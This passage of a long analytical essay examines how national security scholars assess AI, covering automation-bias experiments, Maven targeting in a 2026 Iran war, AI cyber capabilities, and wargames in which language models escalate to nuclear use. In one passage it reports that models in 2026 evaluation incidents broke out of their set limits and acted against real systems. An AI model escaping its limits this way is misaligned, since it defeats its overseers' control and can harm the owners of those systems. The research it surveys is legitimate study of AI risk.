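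A rough correction assumes that people did as well in the test as in practice. On that assumption, cadets would have rejected about half of the recommendations that would have corrected a mistake, and the public about four-fifths. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, cadets would have switched about one time in nine, and the public about one time in three. These numbers are only indicative, because the test rounds were harder than practice, but they suggest that cadets made both kinds of error less often. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less aversion, though their own count seemed to contradict it.

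Technical literacy does not obviously explain the cadets' advantage. This study found no relationship between people's AI background scores and how often they followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjustment for the scores. The study tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. Still, the score apparently does not capture well whatever protected the cadets.

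The difference might have come from West Point's teaching about AI, military training in general, or skill at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

The two samples also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen a chatbot make something up. The paper's response is that recognizing aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knew little about AI. This is a fair defense of the task, but people may have become more suspicious of a machine's advice without understanding machines any better.

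The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings, because the study didn't compare cadets before and after training. The article also calls the algorithm a chatbot, although the algorithm only labeled aircraft. Horowitz told the publication that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

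The cadets' greater willingness to follow a well-tested adviser does look like technical literacy in practice. On the paper's lower measure of switching, they changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, but the cadets couldn't have known that, and outside the laboratory it is sensible to ask how much testing a system has had.

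### When belief and performance diverge

Horowitz's 2026 article on strategic stability proposes a model of how trust in a technology changes over time. It compares how well a technology works with how well people believe it works. In a hype period, people believe the technology works better than it does, and automation bias is likely. In a trust gap, the technology has improved but people still doubt it. With enough knowledge and experience, they reach calibration, where their beliefs roughly match its performance.

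Suppose Norland's navy buys software whose convoy plans succeed 60 percent of the time. The officers have seen an impressive demonstration and expect 80 percent, which is 20 points too high. After several failures, they expect only 50 percent. Engineers then improve the software until 90 percent of its plans succeed, but the officers remember the failures and still expect 50 percent, which is now 40 points too low.

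Horowitz cites the Union Army in the American Civil War as a historical example of a trust gap. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by the start of the war, but leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt the army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when told that both had identical capabilities.

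Horowitz calls the model "notional", and it has exceptions. For instance, DVD players improved steadily and people's expectations kept pace. A small trust gap may also be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good missile-warning algorithm is more likely to catch its occasional false alarm.

The model only partly matches the experiments. In Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with the least knowledge distrust AI and those with somewhat more over-rely on it, whereas in the model a community over-relies on AI first and distrusts it later. Both could be true, because the curve compares different people at one moment while the model follows a whole community over time. A scholar therefore can't use the curve to predict how another year of study would change their own judgment.

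People also have trouble telling which period they are in. To find out, they need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, and for AI the measure has to be recent. A scholar who judged language models correctly in 2024 and hasn't looked since is now in a trust gap, because the models have changed while the scholar's opinion has stayed the same. The same scholar may overrate AI at one task and underrate it at another.

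Horowitz's own article cites a 2017 survey to show how much AI researchers disagree about the pace of progress. The average respondent thought AI was about 45 years away from doing mathematical research by itself, and the shortest estimates were around 15 years. The article appeared in spring 2026, and by November AI systems had written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Horowitz was not endorsing the forecast, and he knows more about AI than most people in his field. His failing here was relying on an old survey, which is different from not understanding machine learning.

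### Distance from the people who build it

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offers another reason why people in the middle may be too confident. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he studied how engineers and officials came to believe that nuclear missiles would land where they were aimed. The people who produced the test data had doubts because they knew how many assumptions it contained. Officials who were committed to the missile programs but didn't produce the data had the fewest doubts. People further away were more skeptical, and some of them favored a rival weapon such as the bomber. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology's makers therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie calls this dip the "certainty trough" in a 1998 chapter of the same name.

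MacKenzie's trough and Horowitz and Kahn's curve both put the most trusting people in the middle, but they are different findings because MacKenzie's middle is a social position. A program manager could have an engineering degree and still be too certain, because the manager sees the finished results and has a career that depends on them. A think-tank researcher who hears about a military AI system mainly from the office that runs it is in the same position. More lessons in machine learning wouldn't help that researcher much, but a frank conversation with someone who tests the system probably would.

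MacKenzie also uses "uncertainty" to mean specifically doubt about what a technology's supporters claim. Hunter and Bowen, who called predictions of AI in command "dangerously wrong", would count as highly uncertain in this sense, although they were very sure of their own position. The trough therefore can't explain confident pessimism. It also doesn't cover forecasts, since people can doubt the system they are building and still expect a great deal from the next one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did.

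### From aircraft to assessments

None of the participants in these experiments was a security scholar, and their task differed from a scholar's. They had a few seconds to choose between two answers about one picture. A scholar assessing AI has months, can read the evidence and ask other people, and usually has to judge a whole class of systems without receiving advice from any of them. People who rely too much on a recommendation may also overestimate the technology, but not necessarily. A scholar could think AI is overrated in general and still accept a chatbot's summary of an article without checking it.

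Comparing what people believe AI can do with what it has been shown to do comes closer to testing how well they judge its capabilities. A few questions in the 2026 survey of American national security practitioners allow this comparison. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, what AI agents could already do. Ninety-five percent thought that agents could help experts with analysis, 92 percent that they could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent that they could match human experts on specific tasks.

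The survey closed on July 15, 2026. Six days later OpenAI disclosed a security incident during one of its model evaluations, and within weeks Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published their own reports. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, models in the incidents disclosed that summer broke out of their set limits and acted against real systems, showing that AI could carry out a hack from start to finish. The large majority who said agents could find vulnerabilities unaided were therefore right, and at most three or four respondents were too skeptical.

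At least on this point, these respondents were in neither a hype period nor a trust gap. But they were specialists judging the present state of their own field, and by the end of 2025 models had already done very well on professional cybersecurity problems. The people in Epoch AI's survey who underestimated that progress had the harder task of forecasting it a year ahead.

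## From AI capability to national power

The cybersecurity specialists who judged AI agents correctly in the summer of 2026 were assessing capability. Whether such agents make the United States stronger than China is a different question, and AI researchers have no obvious advantage in answering it. Security scholars have spent decades studying how armed forces adopt new technology, and they have learned that the inventor often doesn't gain the most.

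Norland's navy has bought convoy software that now produces good plans nine times out of ten. To use it, the navy needs money for licenses and computers in the right year's budget, and data that three commands may keep in three incompatible formats. It may have to revise its doctrine, the written guidance on how it fights, if that prescribes large convoys at regular intervals, because the software usually plans small ones at odd hours. The harbor staff need training, and somebody has to overrule the escort commander, who has always chosen the routes. If the navy fails at any of this, supplies may reach the island no sooner, even though the software would still score 90 percent in a test.

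### Carriers and machine tools

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. One of its main examples is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain was the best at using battleships, so its admirals saw the carrier mostly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. This approach was hard to copy even after everyone understood it, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

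Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains such cases by how much money and reorganization an innovation requires. Rich states keep their lead when an innovation mainly requires money, but a leading power may fall behind when it requires deep reorganization, because the people who would have to approve the change owe their rank to the old way of fighting. Project Maven was easy to adopt in 2018 because no pilot lost status when a machine sorted drone video. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, threatened the existing order more, and the US military didn't fund it.

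Horowitz argued that who gains most from AI depends on how fast its military uses spread, so he did not predict a winner. If those uses stay close to commercial products, they should spread quickly, as railroads did, and being first will bring little lasting advantage. If they come out of secret defense research, or if training the best algorithms costs more than most states can pay, the leaders could stay ahead for a long time. He was right to leave the question open, since eight years later the experts Brandt and Segal surveyed were still almost evenly split on whether the ability to build the most advanced models would spread.

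Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, presents a related theory of economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that scholars pay too much attention to which state first introduces a major innovation. A general-purpose technology such as electricity raises a country's productivity only when many industries use it, which usually takes decades. The country that spreads it most widely therefore gains most in the long run. Spreading it depends less on a few brilliant inventors than on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, a large supply of competent engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

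Ding's case from the late 19th and early 20th centuries compares Germany and the United States. The United States became the strongest economy even though German firms dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, which suggests that leading the most advanced industry was not decisive. Ding explains the outcome mainly by machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American manufacturers used them to make sewing machines, bicycles and later cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers who could set up this kind of production. The United States also had more people and a huge domestic market, so the case can't establish how much the engineers contributed.

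Ding judged the United States better placed than China to build the skills that AI requires, because its computer scientists work in more parts of the economy. Horowitz and Kahn reason similarly but worry that China may already be ahead in adopting robots. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a country can have more computer scientists and still install fewer robots. Knowing how neural networks learn would not help much to resolve it.

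### Why war may suit AI badly

In "War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus" (2023), Lindsay argues that even an army eager to adopt AI may find that war lacks the conditions that made AI successful in business. An online store observes millions of similar purchases and can rely on courts to enforce its contracts. Wars are rare, no comparable legal order governs them, and the enemy tries to hide information.

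Lindsay also criticizes the habit of imagining a robot in a soldier's place with nothing else changed. Cars replaced horses only after people had built roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. A machine gun would devastate ancient Greek infantry, but armies rarely fight with spears in a world that can make machine guns. By the time one side has swarms of drones, its opponent will probably have adapted or switched to sabotage and espionage. Lindsay therefore expects armed forces to use AI mostly in their more orderly settings, and to become more complicated organizations as a result. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), a paper for a conference of economists, Lindsay pointed out that the military revolutions brought by gunpowder and aviation also required major changes beyond the weapons.

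Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen put the institutional argument most strongly, holding that the elements most likely to produce geopolitical change are "sociological and institutional, not technological". In one of their examples, Western experts pictured cyber conflict as attacks on computer networks, and few recognized the threat of online propaganda until Russia's campaign against the American political process in 2014–16. The threat grew out of changes that companies and users had made to the internet since the 1990s, and someone who studied only hacking would have overlooked those changes.

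The claim that institutions matter more than technology is convincing for states that have the same technology, but much less so for changes over time. Horowitz notes that in the mid-19th century every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Prussian institutions explain why Prussia gained more than its neighbors, but not why armies could assemble so much faster in 1870 than in 1815, which had a lot to do with railroads. Changes over time matter more for AI than they did for the rifle because AI models improve so much from one year to the next.

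### The case against planning for AGI

Horowitz and Kahn's *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, September 2025) makes the strongest case for studying particular uses of AI instead of AGI. It responds to the view, which had become popular in Washington, that the United States and China are racing toward AGI and the winner will take everything. A congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project-scale effort, and a senator had introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon.

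Horowitz and Kahn object that AI researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race to build it ends. They also doubt that the winner could keep the benefits to itself. A German, Nicolaus Otto, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies in many countries profited from cars, and Ford dominated the early market because of its production methods rather than its engines. A government that concentrates on AGI may also neglect routine work such as buying computers, connecting its databases and teaching its staff to use AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production. China, by contrast, wants AI in widespread use across its industries by 2027.

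Much of this advice would still be good if AGI arrived soon. An agency whose records are too disorganized for a 2025 model will probably also have trouble getting full value from a better one. Horowitz and Kahn still want officials to think about AGI, and they support research funding that would bring it closer.

The article is weaker on the technology. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of the problems that models had in 2022, including "shallow reasoning". Fourteen months later AI had proved VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with shallow reasoning, at least in mathematics. The proofs are weaker evidence against other items on their list, such as the lack of long-term memory. The failure rates also go out of date quickly, like the naval college's convoy tests. Limited technical literacy is not a good explanation for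 these weaknesses, because Horowitz and Kahn have worked on military AI for years and could cite prominent computer scientists, such as Andrew Ng, who doubted that anyone would ever build AGI.

Horowitz takes the possibility of AGI seriously. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he said that if AGI meant instant access to 10,000 Einsteins who never got tired, it would lead to many breakthroughs, such as new ways to find submarines and materials that make aircraft harder to detect by radar. But he doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment or that governments would adopt breakthroughs as soon as companies made them.

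He also explained why a state is unlikely to launch a surprise attack on a rival that is close to AGI. Its leaders would have to believe that AGI brings a sudden jump in power, that coming second is worthless, and that they know exactly what to hit and when. If they had even slight doubts, they would probably try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power. A machine learning researcher could help assess whether the jump would be sudden. The rest of the argument depends on how leaders behave and what their spies can find out.

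AI company executives sometimes claim that advanced AI will bring national power without explaining how. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Donald Trump shortly before his second inauguration that AGI would arrive during his term, and prominent technologists have told officials that whichever country builds it first will gain enormous geopolitical advantages. Altman may be well placed to judge the date, but the advantage depends on how fast rivals copy the system and how well armies use it. Training models doesn't teach people to judge either, and the executives also have products to sell.

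Lindsay is also suspicious of the excitement about AGI, which *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) describes as "white hot". The paper notes that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Horowitz set AGI aside again in his 2026 article on nuclear stability. Other scholars do study it. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts on AI, international relations and national security discuss questions including whether the race to AGI is more dangerous than the uncertain period before it.

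The term "AGI" is vague, which is a good reason to avoid it, but scholars can still study very capable systems. For example, they can ask what would happen to Norland's navy if a model did a staff officer's weekly work for ten dollars, without deciding whether that model counts as AGI.

### Maven in exercises and in Iran

Since 2018 Maven has grown from a project for analyzing video into a targeting system, and it is probably the best-known test of these ideas. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and only 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Their source is a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. They also write that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100. This could be the same finding restated, since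 2,000 is 100 times 20.

The saving would be impressive even if the true figure were much smaller, but not all of it comes from machine learning. Sensors, networks and ordinary databases also improved in the two decades after 2003. The 20 people probably don't include the company engineers who maintain the software, and a unit in an exercise has an easier job than one at war.

Institutions clearly mattered. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz called General Donahue, who had commanded the corps, a visionary for experimenting with AI, and a less interested commander might have left the software unused. But technology mattered at least as much, since no reorganization in 2003 would have let 20 people do the work of 2,000. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen's claim therefore explains the difference between this corps and other units better than the difference between 2003 and the 2020s.

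The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

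In 2023 Lindsay joked that war at machine speed was ten years away "and it always will be". This was a poor forecast, because much of the targeting process had sped up within three years. Lindsay's expectation that AI would work best in orderly settings did better, since Maven is largely a tool for headquarters. The number of targets is also little evidence of power, because it measures how much the American military did. To judge what the United States gained, one would need to know how Iran's government responded.

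One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. In June The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it.

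Each of the suspected causes would be evidence for a different view. If the intelligence was out of date, software that worked perfectly could still have passed on the wrong target. If officers ignored warnings, someone had the right information and the organization failed to use it. Over-reliance on AI is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the software recommended, how certain the recommendation appeared and how long people had to check it.

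All three could also be true at once, because speed leaves less time to notice an old record. Many teams must have worked on the 1,000 targets covered in 24 hours, and they had probably prepared many of them before the war. They would therefore have had more time per target than a single team, which would have had less than a minute and a half for each. But if an army gives the same number of checkers ten times as many targets, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

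The Minab strike is therefore weaker evidence for the institutional argument than it first appears. A more capable system might have reduced the risk, for instance by comparing every target file with the latest satellite image and flagging any building whose use seemed to have changed. Tired staff tend to skip such tedious work. Someone would still have had to act on the flag, though, and the reports of ignored warnings suggest that this might not have happened.

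### When AI does some of the converting

Training, paperwork and software integration slow the adoption of a technology largely because people have to do them. Unlike a steam engine, AI can do some of the work that its own adoption requires. This is the best reply to the institutional argument, and it applies even to fairly simple AI systems.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of The Economist, described how this works with small attack drones in Ukraine. Elite pilots told him they hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time, while average pilots managed perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With software that guides the drone over the last few hundred meters, the hit rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. An average pilot would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to seven. The sources of these figures may have reasons to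 exaggerate, but even half the improvement would be large.

Armies usually need training, among other things, to turn a capability into military power, and here the software replaced much of that training. An army with few skilled pilots gains more from this than an army with many, so the balance between them shifts without any institution having to improve first.

General-purpose models can take over a wider range of work. In Norland, one could write a program that merges the three sets of port records, draft a new convoy doctrine for the officers to debate, and design exercises for the harbor staff. People would need to check the results, since even Claude Fable 5.2 fails at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Still, the navy could finish in weeks what might have taken a contractor a year. The model can't transfer money between budgets or overrule the escort commander, so waiting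 for people to make these decisions would soon account for most of the remaining delay.

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, thinks officials tend to overlook such possibilities. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he recalled that when the personal computer appeared, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing. Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and in the Biden White House, said officials would agree that AI was a big deal and then suggest using it to speed up one process by 30 percent. Collins also pointed out that a general-purpose model doesn't fit a government where each office is used to buying its own specialized system.

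Technical literacy might well help here, because an official who knows that one model can do many jobs is more likely to look for those jobs. Danzig's first complaint was that senior officials had far too little expertise in AI. But he also blamed the lack of competition. A start-up can drive an old company out of business, but nobody can found a rival US Navy, so better-informed admirals would still face that problem.

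Danzig shares Horowitz's doubts about AGI, and thinks some people in government use the prospect of AGI as an excuse to wait. But he considers existing capabilities urgent, above all in cybersecurity. AI can automate both attacks on software and its defense, which gives the first state to use it this way what he called a "significant but perishable" advantage. That state can repair its own systems before others attack them, or plant hidden ways into an opponent's.

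In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

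Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a port's booking program crashes when a ship's name is too long. To exploit it, an attacker has to write code that uses the crash to take control of the computer, which often requires rare skills. A model that is good at exploiting flaws therefore reduces the number of specialists a state needs. Even if the model finds no new flaws, attackers can use it to exploit publicly known ones that the port hasn't fixed. They would benefit less against well-defended targets, where they usually need a flaw that the defender doesn't know about.

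Epoch AI's findings therefore support part of the reply. A jump in capability can remove one obstacle to gaining power from AI, the shortage of skilled attackers, but it leaves others in place. In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz recalled how hard Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had been to carry out, and doubted that a state could break into a hardened network whenever it liked. He was speaking before Mythos, and AI has since carried out hacks from start to finish, but an attacker who wants to halt operations at a particular port on a particular day still needs to know a lot about that port.

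Defenders depend on institutions even more, because a software fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Anthropic launched a model of the same class as Mythos Preview for general use on June 9, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). A port that updates its computers once a year would have gained little from a head start of about two months.

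### Which claims assume a ceiling

Several of the security scholars' claims don't depend on how capable AI becomes. One is that advantage is relative, so owning a model gives Norland no edge over a rival that uses the same one equally well. Anyone who believes that the first state with AGI will dominate the rest has to explain why the others couldn't copy the technology, so Horowitz's question about how fast a technology spreads applies to AGI as well.

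Physical resources will also remain necessary for a long time. AI might design a better cargo ship and run the shipyard more efficiently, but the yard would still need steel and months of work. People will also keep making some decisions, including the choice of goals that Goldfarb and Lindsay emphasized, for as long as states reserve those decisions for them.

Other claims hold only if AI stays below a certain level of capability. Ding's theory gives engineers a central role because they had to adapt machine tools to the manufacture of products such as sewing machines and bicycles. If a model can learn what a hospital or a shipyard needs and write the software for it, a country may be able to spread AI with fewer engineers, and access to computing power may matter more. Ding may still be right about AI, because people who know both the technology and the industry may remain essential, but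 the history of sewing machines and bicycles is poor evidence on that question.

Lindsay's argument that AI needs many chances to practice is likewise strong for a system that learns one task from examples of that task, but weaker for a general-purpose model that can transfer what it learned elsewhere. The related argument that enemies hide information doesn't weaken in the same way, though a better model may infer more from the available information. Comparisons with electricity also assume a limit on AI's capabilities. Electricity took more than a century to get from the first battery to most homes, and people had to invent everything in between, whereas AI may do some of the inventing needed for its own spread.

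Horowitz explicitly limited his 2018 article to narrow AI because he thought such systems were the most likely to affect armed forces "over the next two decades". Eight years later, a general-purpose language model was reportedly part of the system that the United States used in Iran. But Horowitz had cited surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely about the pace of progress, including one that put the chance of AI being able to write a best-selling book by 2049 at 50 percent. Given such answers, his focus on narrow AI was reasonable in 2018, and greater technical literacy would probably not have changed his mind.

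## Security scholars who test language models themselves

Horowitz had no general-purpose model to try when he wrote in 2018, but scholars can now give a language model a crisis scenario and see what it does. Several have done so, often with engineers, and their claims about AI are more specific and easier to check than most in the field. But many test one or two models in one setup and draw conclusions about language models in general.

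### Two studies from before ChatGPT

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers, with 15 to 19 people at each. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Edward Geist is a historian. Andrew Lohn is an engineer who had used AI to route drones and identify whale calls, according to the World Economic Forum (2018).

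At the second workshop, participants discussed whether AI could find all of a rival's nuclear missile launchers, which would make a first strike more tempting. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group argued that a state could keep its launchers hidden, because most machine learning can be fooled by inputs designed for the purpose. This group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another tries to detect them. Technical knowledge evidently affected the groups' conclusions, although the workshop couldn't establish which group was right.

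Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI could plausibly advise leaders on at least some aspects of escalation. Within about five years of that forecast, language models could write such advice, good or bad. Geist and Lohn also thought, as Cummings did two years later, that an AI system that didn't work could still matter strategically if rivals believed it did. That argument has held up better than the 2040 date because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

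Lohn then worked with Ben Buchanan, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova at Georgetown University on *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), which tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks. The model was best at writing many short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial. It did well at turning a headline into a story, especially after further training, and reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a different point of view. It could imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory and, with a person's help, write messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups.

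The sixth task tested persuasion. Americans who read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people were twice as likely to oppose sanctions on China as those who read none. As Buchanan and colleagues made clear, this measures what a person and a model can do together. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published 18 months before ChatGPT, concluded that governments such as China's and Russia's could use a model like GPT-3 for propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, including Russian and Chinese ones, but said the models did not seem to have won them a much larger audience. The paper was right about the capability, but the political effect was smaller than one might have feared. Testing GPT-3 directly probably helped the researchers judge what it could do, though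 people who already expected a lot from it were also more likely to spend months testing it.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The team included Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs wargames. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. It ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), or 150 simulations in total.

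Each action scored 2^x − 4, where x ran from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear use. De-escalation scored −2, a show of force 4 and a nuclear strike 60, so a country would need 30 de-escalatory acts to offset one strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

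The models differed widely, however. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 percent of its actions and GPT-4-Base in 7 percent. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." But OpenAI had not trained the model to follow instructions or avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately because it did not represent deployed models. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful as history and for its method.

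Kenneth Payne, who had asked GPT-3 about submarines for the 2024 forum, has since built a much more demanding test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

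By Payne's count, 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear weapons. That figure may be slightly too high, because he counted every option from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the higher options only threaten or prepare an attack on cities. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war.

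GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. A researcher who ran only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious to be useful.

The deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. According to the prompt in one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". According to the prompt in another, all options had to be considered. But GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in a third game, which was about mining rights and contained no such hint. So the deadline probably mattered, though the wording may have added to its effect.

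### Behavior in a game and behavior in use

Payne suggests that AI systems may not share human intuitions about where the nuclear "red lines" are. His game is weak evidence for this because its rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the outcome. The models couldn't see the numbers attached to the options, but they saw the results of every turn. They may have refused to make concessions simply because that was a good way to play.

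The models were also playing characters. Gemini called its unpredictability a tool, which is less alarming given that the leader it was playing, "Premier Beta", was described as unpredictable, dramatic and cunning. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good answer for the differences between models, but it doesn't show how much of their shared escalation came from the game itself.

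People playing the same game would provide a useful comparison. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which older models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That is better evidence that people and models behave differently, but it still comes from a game. At a real headquarters, a model might summarize reports or compare three plans for an officer who can reject all of them. Researchers would have to test the model on that work to learn how it behaves there.

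Payne lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the latest Sonnet, but Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 five months earlier. Gemini 3 Flash was Google's faster, cheaper model rather than its strongest, so the term "frontier models" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement. Payne warns that newer versions may behave differently.

### What fewer than 50 words changed

Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Jonathan Panter, a political scientist, tested how much the results of Rivera's game depended on its setup. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

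In some versions they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's next word has a 90 percent chance of being "wait" and a 10 percent chance of being "attack". At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, which lowers the chance of "attack" to about 1.2 percent. Near zero, the model almost always outputs "wait".

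In other versions they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarized research on escalation. Another told the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking its adversaries, and a third told it to think about ways to de-escalate.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
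| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Think about objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The model stopped using nuclear weapons when given the de-escalation prompt. Rivera and colleagues had urged caution, writing that countermeasures were hard to devise because the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature.

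Elbaum and Panter's experiment is good evidence that results from a single prompt are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the models are safe to use. They expected Mistral to escalate more than the models in the earlier study, which would have made it a hard test. But its starting score of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87, if the scores are comparable. A lower temperature also helps only when the model's most likely choice is peaceful. If "attack" had a 90 percent probability, lowering the temperature would make an attack almost certain.

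The score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, as they acknowledge, so a government that gave in to every demand would score very well. Payne's games suggest why this matters, since GPT-5.2 was most restrained in the games it lost. An army would want to know whether the extra words improve a model's advice or only make it milder.

Differences between models make it even harder to generalize. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Although all the models ran at temperature zero, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

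### Trials at the US Army War College

The Army War College has tested language models on work closer to what a real staff does. In late May 2025 it used Donovan, a Scale AI product, in a weeklong classified wargame. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and couldn't recall earlier exchanges unless someone managed its memory.

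Their article names the product, Donovan, but not the model inside it, and Scale AI says Donovan is not tied to any one model. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, identify the model used in a game that July as GPT-4o, which may also have been used in May. OpenAI had released GPT-4o a year earlier and had since released models that were better at calculation.

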